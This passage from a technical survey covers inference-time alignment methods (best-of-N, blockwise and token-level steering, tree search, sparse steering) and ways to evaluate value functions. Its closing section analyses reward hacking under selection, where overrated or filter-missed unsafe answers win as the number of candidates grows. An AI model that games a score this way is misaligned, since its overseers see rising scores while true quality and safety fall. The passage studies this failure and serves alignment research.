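The formula above follows from ranking all possible answers by score. Let $u$ be the share of the frozen model's probability that lies below a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, $u$ has the density $Nu^{N-1}$, because the other N − 1 draws must all land lower. The divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ under that density, which gives the formula. If some answers tie or come up repeatedly, the true divergence is smaller.

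The limit is 1.2 nats for eight candidates and 3.2 for 64. Reaching 10 nats, the ceiling in Mudgal and colleagues' comparisons, would take about 60,000 candidates.

### Choosing block by block

Blockwise selection applies the same idea to short pieces of text. The frozen model writes $K$ short continuations, a value function scores them, and the program continues from the one with the highest score. Weak-to-strong search with a single draft works the same way, except that it doesn't use a value function for scoring.

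With eight candidates and blocks of 25 tokens, the frozen model again writes 4,000 tokens. The scorer runs 160 times instead of eight, but the first words can appear after 25 tokens instead of 500.

Selection now acts 20 times on one answer, so it steers much harder. When the reward was the length of the answer, Mudgal and colleagues got about the same length and divergence from six candidates per block as from best-of-50. The limit on the divergence explains how this is possible, because it applies to each block separately:

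$$\mathrm{KL} \le \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right) \times \text{number of blocks}$$

Three blocks with six candidates each have a limit of 2.9 nats, the same as best-of-50. But in the running example, 20 blocks with eight candidates each have a limit of 24 nats. To be sure of staying below 10 nats, the program could use at most three candidates per block.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection improved answers substantially but did not match best-of-N at the same divergence. Among block sizes up to 32 tokens, shorter blocks generally did worse. The value functions in this test were much less accurate than the reward model even on finished answers, and blockwise selection relies on them at every block.

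A program can generate more candidates for some blocks than for others. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) compares schedules with the same total number of candidates. For four blocks, an even schedule might be 3, 3, 3 and 3 candidates, and a front-loaded one 6, 3, 2 and 1. GPT-4.1 compared the steered answers with unsteered ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts that test harmlessness, the front-loaded schedule won 78.0% of these comparisons, while best-of-30 won 68.7% with the same budget. With Mistral-7B, on school math problems, the figures were 77.2% and 53.7%. With Pythia-6.9B, the front-loaded schedule won slightly less often than best-of-30 in math.

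Generating more candidates for early blocks usually worked better than generating the same number for every block, which usually worked better than generating more for later blocks. Quamar and colleagues attribute this to the variance among candidates' scores, which fell by more than 75% from the first block to the fourth. Extra candidates help little when they all score about the same.

### Reweighting each token

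Token-level steering repeats the calculation from the first section's worked example at every position. The program appends each of the frozen model's $k$ most likely next tokens to the text, scores each result with the value function, reweights the candidates and samples one. It considers only $k$ tokens because scoring the whole vocabulary would take tens of thousands of calls per position. A token outside the top $k$ is therefore never chosen, however high its value.

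| Method | Tokens the frozen model writes | Score calls | Length written before the first words appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 500 | 0 | 1 token |
| Best-of-8 | 4,000 | 8 | 500 tokens |
| Blocks of 25 tokens, eight candidates | 4,000 | 160 | 25 tokens |
| Every token, eight candidates | 500 | 4,000 | 1 token |
| Every token, with a scorer that rates the whole vocabulary in one call | 500 | 500 | 1 token |

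A call on a finished answer reads 500 tokens, while a call on a candidate token reads only that token if the program has stored the scorer's intermediate results for the earlier text. With this storage, the scorer reads 4,000 candidate tokens in total under any of the three eight-candidate methods. Without it, the scorer has to read the whole answer so far for every candidate in token-level steering, which adds up to about a million tokens.

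The size of the scorer matters most for token-level steering. If the scorer is as large as the frozen model, the two together make 4,500 full-size passes, nine times as many as without steering. A much smaller scorer adds little computation but still delays every token.

A scorer that rates all possible next tokens at once needs far fewer calls. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) built one in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* and cut the average time to generate a summary from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds. They also trained it to estimate the reward of the best possible completion instead of the average reward across completions.

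Ranking prefixes by average reward can give a different order from ranking them by their best completion. Suppose one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The first prefix has the best completion but a lower average reward. Its soft value is 5.3 at $\lambda = 1$, which is above the second prefix's 4, but falls to 1.7 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

Finer control doesn't always produce better answers. In Mudgal and colleagues' tests, blockwise selection improved helpfulness and harmlessness a great deal, while token-level steering had little effect. One more token usually changes the value only slightly, so errors in the score can easily be larger than the real difference between two candidates.

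### Looking further ahead

Tree search examines several possible continuations before it commits to a token. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used it with the value model from PPO training, which developers usually discard. Before writing each token, the program runs a number of simulations, each with four stages:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current text, the program follows a path of tokens until it reaches a text it has not explored. At each step it uses almost the same formula as RAIN, which favors tokens with a high value and likely tokens with few visits.
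2. **Expand.** The language model lists the likeliest next tokens after that text.
3. **Evaluate.** The value model scores the text.
4. **Back up.** The program updates the average values and visit counts along the path.

After the last simulation, the program draws the next token from those it has tried, favoring the ones with the most visits. The standard algorithm gives untried tokens a value of zero. Liu and colleagues' value model could give scores in the tens, so the search kept returning to tokens it had already tried. They fixed this by giving each untried token the value of the text before it.

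Each simulation calls both models once. With only eight simulations per token, the running example takes 4,000 calls to each model. Liu and colleagues used up to 50 simulations per token. By their simple estimate, 50 simulations make writing 100 times slower, although the program can reuse part of the tree for the next token.

When the task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, tree search raised the success rate from 52% to 87%. Using the same value model only to reweight the top ten tokens did much worse. Best-of-50, which used the value model to choose among 50 finished answers, stayed at 51%. Since each answer had a 52% chance of success, nearly every set of 50 must have contained a positive one, so the value model was evidently poor at ranking finished texts. Best-of-N would have been a stronger competitor with a better scorer. For a general chatbot, tree search raised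 the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75. All the language models in these tests had already been trained with PPO, so we can infer little from them about tree search on an untuned model.

Another way to look ahead is to let the frozen model finish the answer several times and see what rewards it gets. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, use this to sample from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ without training a value function:

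1. The frozen model writes $M$ candidate continuations.
2. It completes each candidate $K$ times, and the program averages $e^{\lambda r}$ over the completions.
3. The program draws one candidate, with a probability proportional to its average.
4. It repeats the process from there, for $I$ rounds in all.

The average in step 2 estimates the exponential of $\lambda$ times the soft value. The program doesn't need to multiply this average by the frozen model's probabilities, because likely continuations already appear more often among the candidates. With a single round and a very large $\lambda$, the method becomes best-of-N.

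Li and colleagues prove that the output approaches $\pi^*$ as $M$ and $K$ grow. Apart from logarithmic factors, their limit on the error is proportional to

$$\frac{I}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{I}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Halving it takes four times as many candidates and four times as many completions. The constants in the full formula also grow exponentially with $\lambda$ times the range of the reward, so strong guidance can require far more samples.

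In the running example, four rounds with eight candidates per round and three completions per candidate use 22,000 tokens, more than five times as many as best-of-8. The model also has to write complete answers before the first candidate can be chosen, so the first words appear no sooner than with best-of-8.

The tests used a reward that needs no reward model. A completion scored 1 if its final answer matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise, which suits math problems but not judgments of tone or tact. Across four tests of math, coding and science, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.6% without steering, 66.3% with best-of-N and 69.3% with ETS. Best-of-N took 5.2 times as long as ordinary writing, and ETS took 7.4 times as long. ETS beat best-of-N on competition math (72.4% to 65.2%) and coding (71.3% to 67.1%), but the two scored about the same on school math and science.

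Li and colleagues also tried having a smaller model write the completions. To correct for this, the program weights each completion by its probability under the large model divided by its probability under the small one. Using the smaller model cut the time to 5.3 times that of ordinary writing, but accuracy fell to 66.5%, about what best-of-N achieves in a similar time.

### Following the gradient of the score

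The methods so far choose among tokens the frozen model already considers likely. A reward model can also suggest tokens of its own. It is a neural network, so one backward pass through it gives the gradient $g$, which estimates how the reward would change if any token in the vocabulary took the place of the current one:

$$r(\text{with token } j) - r(\text{with the current token}) \approx g_j - g_{\text{current}}$$

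*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses this estimate only where the frozen model is uncertain. At such a position, its method, GGRO, inserts the token whose gradient predicts the largest increase in reward. The frozen model then continues from that token to the next uncertain position. GGRO tries this several times and keeps the segment with the highest reward. The paper's formula for choosing the token has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, and would pick the token that lowers the reward most.

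If one token in ten triggers an insertion, the running example has 50 segments of about ten tokens. Eight attempts at each segment require about 4,000 generated tokens, 400 scores and 400 backward passes.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GGRO raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, from 44.1% to 54.0%, while best-of-64 reached 52.5%. Most of this gain remained when Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and sampled segments from the frozen model, which gave 52.9%. The gradient mattered more in a safety test, where attackers got harmful answers 26% of the time with it and 38% without it. This is probably because the frozen model's own samples in that test contained few good answers to select.

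GGRO took 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, while best-of-64 took 1,293. On dialogue, where answers were short, GGRO was slower, taking 252 minutes compared with 201 for best-of-64. GGRO also needs the reward model's weights, so it can't use a judge that is available only through a commercial service.

An older approach, representation editing, changes the numbers inside the frozen model instead of its tokens. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, describe RE-Control, a 2024 method of this kind. It adds a vector $u_t$ to the model's internal state $z_t$ just before the last layer turns it into token probabilities:

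$$p(y_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[W(z_t + u_t) + b\big]$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the last layer. RE-Control finds $u_t$ by following the gradient of a value function, which its developers trained on data collected from 349,000 prompts. Kanai and colleagues replace the gradient with trial and error. Their program adds random vectors, has the model write complete answers and scores them. It then averages the vectors, giving more weight to those that led to high rewards, and starts the next round from that average. Rewards rose faster than with best-of-N for the same number of answers, but the user has to wait for several rounds of complete answers.

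### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Steering every token uses most of the computation at positions where the score can change the model's choice very little. Suppose the better of two tokens has a value one point higher, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the frozen model gives that token a 50% probability, steering raises it to 73%. If the frozen model gives it 2%, steering raises it only to about 5%. Hu and colleagues therefore steer only some positions and let the frozen model write the rest, a method they call sparse steering.

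Their program decides by entropy, a measure of how evenly the frozen model spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

$$H_t = -\sum_z \pi_0(z \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_0(z \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The entropy $H_t$ is 0 when one token is certain and 1.39 nats when four tokens are equally likely. If $H_t$ exceeds a threshold, the program scores the ten likeliest tokens and reweights them as usual. Otherwise it draws from the frozen model's probabilities. With a threshold of 1.0, it would not reweight the first section's three-token example, because probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90. The check adds almost no computation because the frozen model computes these probabilities anyway.

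Hu and colleagues compared entropy with other ways of choosing positions, on harmful requests and general instructions, with one small Qwen and one small Llama model:

- A random rule steers each position with a fixed probability. It did worse than entropy throughout, so steering less often is not enough by itself.
- A positional rule steers only the first tokens of the answer. It kept up with entropy on harmful requests when the program steered few tokens, but soon stopped improving, and it did poorly on general instructions.
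- An attention rule steers where the model has just looked far back in the text, which may mark the start of a new thought. Its results were less consistent.
- A rule based on the jump in entropy from one token to the next also did worse than entropy itself.

The positions that entropy selects help explain the results for the positional rule. On harmful requests, they cluster near the beginning, where the model either starts to comply or refuses, but on general instructions they are spread more evenly. Quamar and colleagues found that favoring early blocks helped in math too, but their program still searched the later blocks, which the positional rule does not. Lin and Zhang's experiments also support using entropy as the trigger. When they used the probability of the most likely token instead, GGRO did worse on all three tests.

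In larger tests, which added questions that invite common misconceptions, results usually peaked when the program steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more tokens did not improve results further and sometimes made them worse. The best threshold was close to 1.0 for most models and tasks, although the share of tokens above it varied. Harmful requests made the models more uncertain, so the program steered more tokens at the same threshold.

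At the peak, however, sparse steering was not always better than steering every token. The table gives average scores from a separate reward model and from GPT-4o, which rated 100 answers per test from 1 to 10.

| Model and test | Reward: unsteered | Reward: every token | Reward: sparse | GPT-4o: unsteered | GPT-4o: every token | GPT-4o: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
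| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Sparse steering got a clearly higher reward than steering every token only with the Qwen models on general instructions. In those cases, raising $\lambda$ while steering every token could also make answers worse. Elsewhere the two methods were about equal, so the main benefit of sparse steering is that it takes less computation.

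In the running example, steering 20% of tokens cuts the score calls from 4,000 to 800. Hu and colleagues found that steering this share was enough to match best-of-8 in most of their tests. With ten candidates and a scorer as large as the frozen model, they estimate that steering takes about twice the compute of ordinary writing, while best-of-8 takes eight times. They leave out the frozen model's own pass over each token, which would raise the figure for steering to three times, and the scoring of the eight finished answers, which would raise the figure for best-of-8.

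Entropy is a rough guide to which tokens matter. When a model is 97% sure of a harmful opening, entropy is low at the point where a correction would help most, so the program would skip that token. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later in the answer.

Sparse steering can also be combined with best-of-N by steering each candidate lightly and keeping the best one. The combination needed far fewer candidates than best-of-N alone to reach the same quality, and the time fell from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B and from 51.5 to 2.7 seconds with Llama-3.2-3B. These tests processed one item at a time. If best-of-N also generated its candidates one after another, generating them in parallel would narrow the gap. The combination also used about twice as much memory, because the value model has to be loaded alongside the frozen language model.

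## Finding out which value function is better

Which differences between two value functions matter depends on how the program applies the score. Two functions can give very different numbers and still steer a model identically, or steer it differently even though they rank all answers the same way.

### Differences that change the output

Suppose the frozen model can give four answers to a prompt, and two scores rank them in the same order. One score puts wide gaps between the answers and the other puts narrow gaps. The last three columns give the probability of each answer after steering.

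| Answer | Frozen probability | Wide score | Narrow score | Best-of-2, either score | Reweighted by wide score, λ = 1 | Reweighted by narrow score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 10.1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 10.2 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.10 | 3 | 10.3 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

Best-of-2 gives the same result with both scores because it depends only on which of two answers scores higher. The proofs in *Whether or Where?* (2026) use only the ranking, so they hold for any transformation of the score that preserves the order.

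Exponential reweighting also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The narrow score is a tenth of the wide one, plus 10. The added 10 cancels, as any constant does, but shrinking the gaps tenfold removes most of the steering. Setting $\lambda = 10$ restores it exactly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the best policy, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends this result to a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence.

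Adjusting $\lambda$ can't correct the ratios between the gaps. If a score's values for the answers were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3, no value of $\lambda$ would reproduce the wide score's result. With a single $\lambda$ for all prompts, two scores are interchangeable only if one equals the other times a fixed positive number, plus a constant for each prompt.

In token-level steering, any amount that the values of all candidates for the next token share also cancels. A value function that overrates one draft and all its continuations equally would therefore do no harm there. But it could mislead tree search, or weak-to-strong search with several drafts, because these methods compare texts with different beginnings.

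Average scores are therefore a poor guide to which value function is better. A developer can put two value functions' scores on a common scale by replacing each score with the answer's rank among the frozen model's answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that a policy's win rate against the frozen model, as judged by a reward, depends on that reward only through these ranks. However, ranks omit the size of the gaps between scores, which reweighting uses.

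### Agreement with people's choices

The usual test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts how often the score prefers the one people preferred. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define this accuracy as

$$\mathrm{acc}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y, y'\}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(s(y) - s(y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r(y) - r(y'))\big]\Big]$$

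where $s$ is the score under test, $r$ is the true reward behind people's choices, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the signs match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy depends only on rankings, so it measures what best-of-N needs. The strong–weak edge that Rubricon uses to select criteria is a rough substitute when there are no human choices.

How accurate a reward model appears depends heavily on who wrote the answers it is tested on. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and varied how many of the training pairs Pythia had written. The reward model that saw none of Pythia's answers was right on 76.2% of pairs from a public dataset, but on only 58.7% of pairs written by Pythia. The one trained entirely on Pythia's answers was right on 63.0% of the public pairs and 66.0% of Pythia's. A developer who used the public dataset to choose a reward model for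 steering Pythia would pick the one that is worse at judging Pythia's answers.

A value function also has to rank unfinished answers. Rashid and colleagues' test on shortened summaries showed that a good result on finished answers is only weak evidence that a value function ranks unfinished ones well.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six areas (factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety and staying on topic), a value function has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Only the sixth area also tests the size of the gaps between scores. Its questions have several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good value function scores every right answer above every wrong one, and separates right from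 wrong by more than it separates the right answers from each other.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts results in use by having 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Across seven sets of tasks, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak model because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong frozen model.

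They then retrained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models, six of which are shown in the table. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only figures within a column are comparable. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
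| Built on Tulu, two preference datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, only the dataset with other prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Tulu, only the dataset with matching prompts | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| The same, trained for longer | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, preferences deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score also did best with best-of-16, but retraining with it improved the Tulu model by only 0.4 points. This was apparently because the reward model was built from Llama Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt results, though less. Well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all led to nearly the same result after PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan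 to retrain to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Even for best-of-N, a benchmark can be a poor guide when a scorer's use differs from the test. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small scorers for image captions. Two tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations (details that aren't in the image). Benchmark rank did not predict how well the scorers chose among a model's captions. Retraining a scorer on the captioning model's own mistakes lowered its scores on every benchmark, but using it to choose captions cut hallucinations by 5.1 points compared with the model's ordinary captions.

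Reward models are also hard to test on personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its ranking of reward models has a rank correlation of 0.26 with their ranking when used for best-of-N, and 0.37 when used for PPO. Two earlier personalized benchmarks reached at most 0.14.

### An accurate score can be a slow teacher

Retraining needs a score that separates the answers the model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance:

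$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(s(y) - \bar{s})^2\big]$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score of the frozen model's answers. In the four-answer example, the variance is 1 for the wide score and 0.01 for the narrow one. In the simplest case, each training step raises or lowers an answer's logit in proportion to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the weights barely move. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

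Developers can normalize rewards to correct their overall scale, but the likely answers can still end up with similar scores. For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but scored the answers close together. Its reward variance after normalization was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five ordinary reward models. When they trained Pythia-2.8B, the true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. In the first epochs, it rose more slowly even when they trained on the true reward directly than when they used one of the ordinary models, though the gains from ordinary models leveled off sooner and could later reverse.

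After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to illustrate the point, so they don't show that accuracy usually hurts. The "true" reward came from another reward model, ArmoRM, used in place of human judgments.

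None of this affects best-of-N. A perfectly accurate score puts the candidates in their true order, so the program always returns the best one available, and no other score can do better. Token-level reweighting falls between the two cases. Differentiating the formula for the steered policy gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

with the average and the covariance taken under the steered policy. A slightly higher $\lambda$ therefore raises the true reward most when the score agrees with it and also has large gaps. Small gaps matter less here than in retraining, because a developer can raise $\lambda$ without any extra computation.

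Variance depends on the model that writes the answers, so no single reward model is best for every language model. Razin and colleagues prove this for retraining and observe it in tests with Pythia and Llama models. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that base models differ in how far a given value model can steer them.

Some errors in the score even speed up retraining. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start, training first concentrates on it and then stalls. With a faulty score that gives the mediocre answer −1, training concentrates on the best answer without stalling first. The same fault harms best-of-N, because when the best answer isn't among the candidates, the mediocre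 one scores no higher than the worst.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to refine the accuracy measure. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the model's average, since training won't favor those answers. Across 13 reward models and four small language models, it usually predicted the results of retraining better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

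### Judging the finished answers independently

The most direct test is to steer the same frozen model with each score and compare the answers. A different evaluator has to judge them, because every score approves of its own choices. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) suggests a simple way to see how much. Draw N + 1 answers from the frozen model, give N of them to best-of-N and keep the last as its opponent. If there are no ties, the highest-scoring of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to be any of them, so best-of-N wins with probability

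$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

With 16 candidates, even a score that assigned random numbers would have a 94% win rate when measured by that same score, although it had not improved the answers.

Retraining has the same problem. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward used for training could keep rising after the true reward had leveled off.

The evaluator should also come from a different model family than the scorer. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that the reward models tended to favor answers from the model they were built on. If the scorer and the evaluator are built on the same model, they may share that preference. Hu and colleagues' comparison of value functions has this weakness. Shang and colleagues kept their evaluator, ArmoRM, out of training. They also repeated their comparison with a GPT model as judge and found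 similar trends.

Guidance strength can also distort the comparison. The scale of a score is arbitrary, so running two value functions at the same $\lambda$ may favor the one with larger numbers. It is fairer to try several values of $\lambda$ for each and compare the quality of the answers at equal KL divergence from the original model. Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less divergence.

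### Choosing without a score

Best-of-N needs only a ranking, so a program could learn to compare two answers without scoring either. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when a program can learn to choose a good answer this way. In their set-up, every answer is either acceptable or not. The program trains on prompts, several answers to each from the frozen model, and labels showing which answers are acceptable. Given a new prompt and several candidate answers, it must pick an acceptable one.

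One requirement, as in best-of-N, is that the candidates include an acceptable answer. If the frozen model writes one 20% of the time, Hanneke and colleagues' bound gives 24 as the number of candidates needed for a 99% chance of including one, slightly more than the exact formula gives.

The other requirement concerns the possible rules for deciding which answers are acceptable. Suppose we have $d$ pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt. There are $2^d$ ways to choose one winner from every pair. The rules "shatter" the pairs if, for each of these choices, some rule accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs that the rules can shatter.

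Suppose the true rule is either "accept answers up to some length" or "accept answers from some length upward", with the same limit for every prompt. Given one pair of answers, one short and one long, the rule could accept only the short one or only the long one. With two such pairs, no single rule can accept only the short answer in one pair and only the long answer in the other, so the dimension is 1. If any combination of verdicts is possible, the dimension is infinite, because knowing the labels on some answers doesn't help predict the labels on new ones.

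Hanneke and colleagues prove that a program can learn to choose acceptable answers if and only if the alignment dimension is finite. Their method learns a comparator, which predicts which of two answers is better, and then runs a tournament among the candidate answers. A simple knockout among 24 candidates would take 23 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 276. They assume the true rule is among those considered and that every answer is simply good or bad, so their theory doesn't cover finer differences in quality.

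### Preferences that run in circles

A tournament has no natural winner when the group's preferences form a circle. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no score can reproduce the group's choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

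In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026), the program chooses a mixture of answers instead of a single winner. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mixture that no alternative beats more than half the time. The measure of success is the duality gap. For a mixture $\pi$ it comes to

$$2\max_y P(y \text{ preferred to } \pi) - 1$$

In the example, a program that always gives answer A loses to C two-thirds of the time and has a gap of 1/3. A program that chooses each answer a third of the time has a gap of zero. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the equilibrium always picks that answer.

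Hosseini and colleagues describe two algorithms. Best-of-Nash works as follows:

1. The frozen model writes N answers.
2. A preference model estimates how often people would prefer each answer to each of the others.
3. A linear program finds the equilibrium mixture, and the final answer is a random draw from it.

Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with repeated reweighting, which is faster. It starts with equal probabilities for all answers. In each round, it raises the probability of answers that do well against the current mixture, and at the end it averages the mixtures from all rounds. How close either algorithm comes to the equilibrium depends on coverage and on the preference model's errors.

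Both algorithms did substantially better than the frozen model on three preference datasets, and on one of them, a summarization task, they matched the win rate of a retrained model. Best-of-N usually improves on the frozen model too, so these gains alone don't show that circular preferences are common enough to justify comparing every pair of answers. Circular preferences would also make it harder to rank value functions, since answers from value function A could beat those from B, and B's could beat C's, while C's beat A's.

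### The judge's own priorities

When a prompted language model scores the answers, switching to a different model can change which answers win. Tim, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, used 43,960 questions that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025 to measure how language models' priorities differ. Each question sets two values against each other, drawn from 3,302 that Anthropic's Claude had expressed in real conversations. In one question, a volunteer on a cold case asks how police recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, and its answer scored 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing".

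Tim treated each question as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model for each language model. Each value has a strength, which replaces the reward in the formula, and an added term accounts for wording that favors one side.

To test the rankings, Tim fitted them to 90% of the questions and predicted the rest, over 50 random splits. Guessing would give 50%.

| Language model | Contests predicted correctly |
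|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62.4% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |

A single ranking of values describes Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fairly well but the three OpenAI models poorly. Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated. For example, Grok-4 put "dramatic craft" in fiction 7.10 points above "narrative restraint", which corresponds to dramatic craft winning 99.9% of neutrally worded contests between the two. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 1.73 points, or about 85% of contests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked restraint highly. If these models judged stories as they write them, using Grok's scores would push stories toward drama, and using Claude's would push them away from it.

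That last step is an inference, because the questions test how models answer users, not how they score other models' answers. Each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, so many positions in the rankings are uncertain. In longer conversations on 20 selected pairs of values, four models followed their rankings more often than chance. But rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's favorite values did not reduce refusals overall, which suggests that firm rules can override these priorities. A detailed rubric may similarly limit the influence of a judge's priorities, as it did with the exam grades, but a judge asked for the "better" story has to decide what "better" means.

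## When the score is wrong

Choosing the answer with the highest score favors good answers, but it also favors answers whose scores are too high. Raising the score without improving the answers is called reward hacking. A frozen model can't learn to exploit a faulty score the way a retrained model can, but selection can have the same effect, because a large enough sample will contain some answers that score higher than they should.

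Suppose the frozen model gives three kinds of answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Frozen probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 6.25% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overrated | 1% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

If the score is exactly right for 99% of answers but overrates the other 1% enough to rank them above the rest, best-of-N picks an overrated answer whenever the N candidates include one. This happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$.

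| Candidates | Chance that an overrated answer wins | Average score of the winner | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 21% | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.18 | 0.26 |

The true reward peaks at 24 candidates. From 89 candidates on, best-of-N does worse than a single unsteered answer. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score won't notice the decline.

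*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on how often very large errors occur. If the true reward and the error follow the same bell curve, on average half of the top-scoring candidate's lead is error and half is real. Its true reward is then on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean with 10 candidates, 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, they can account for most of the highest scores, and further selection can lower the true reward.

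A safety filter doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers programs that discard answers a learned filter classifies as unsafe, then pick the highest-scoring answer from the rest. The filter lets some unsafe answers through, and picking the highest score can favor them. If the overrated answers in the example were unsafe ones the filter had missed, best-of-64 would still return one nearly half the time.

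### How much an inaccurate score costs

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how close a program can come to the best true reward $r$ when it sees only a score $s$. They measure the score's quality by its mean squared error over the frozen model's answers:

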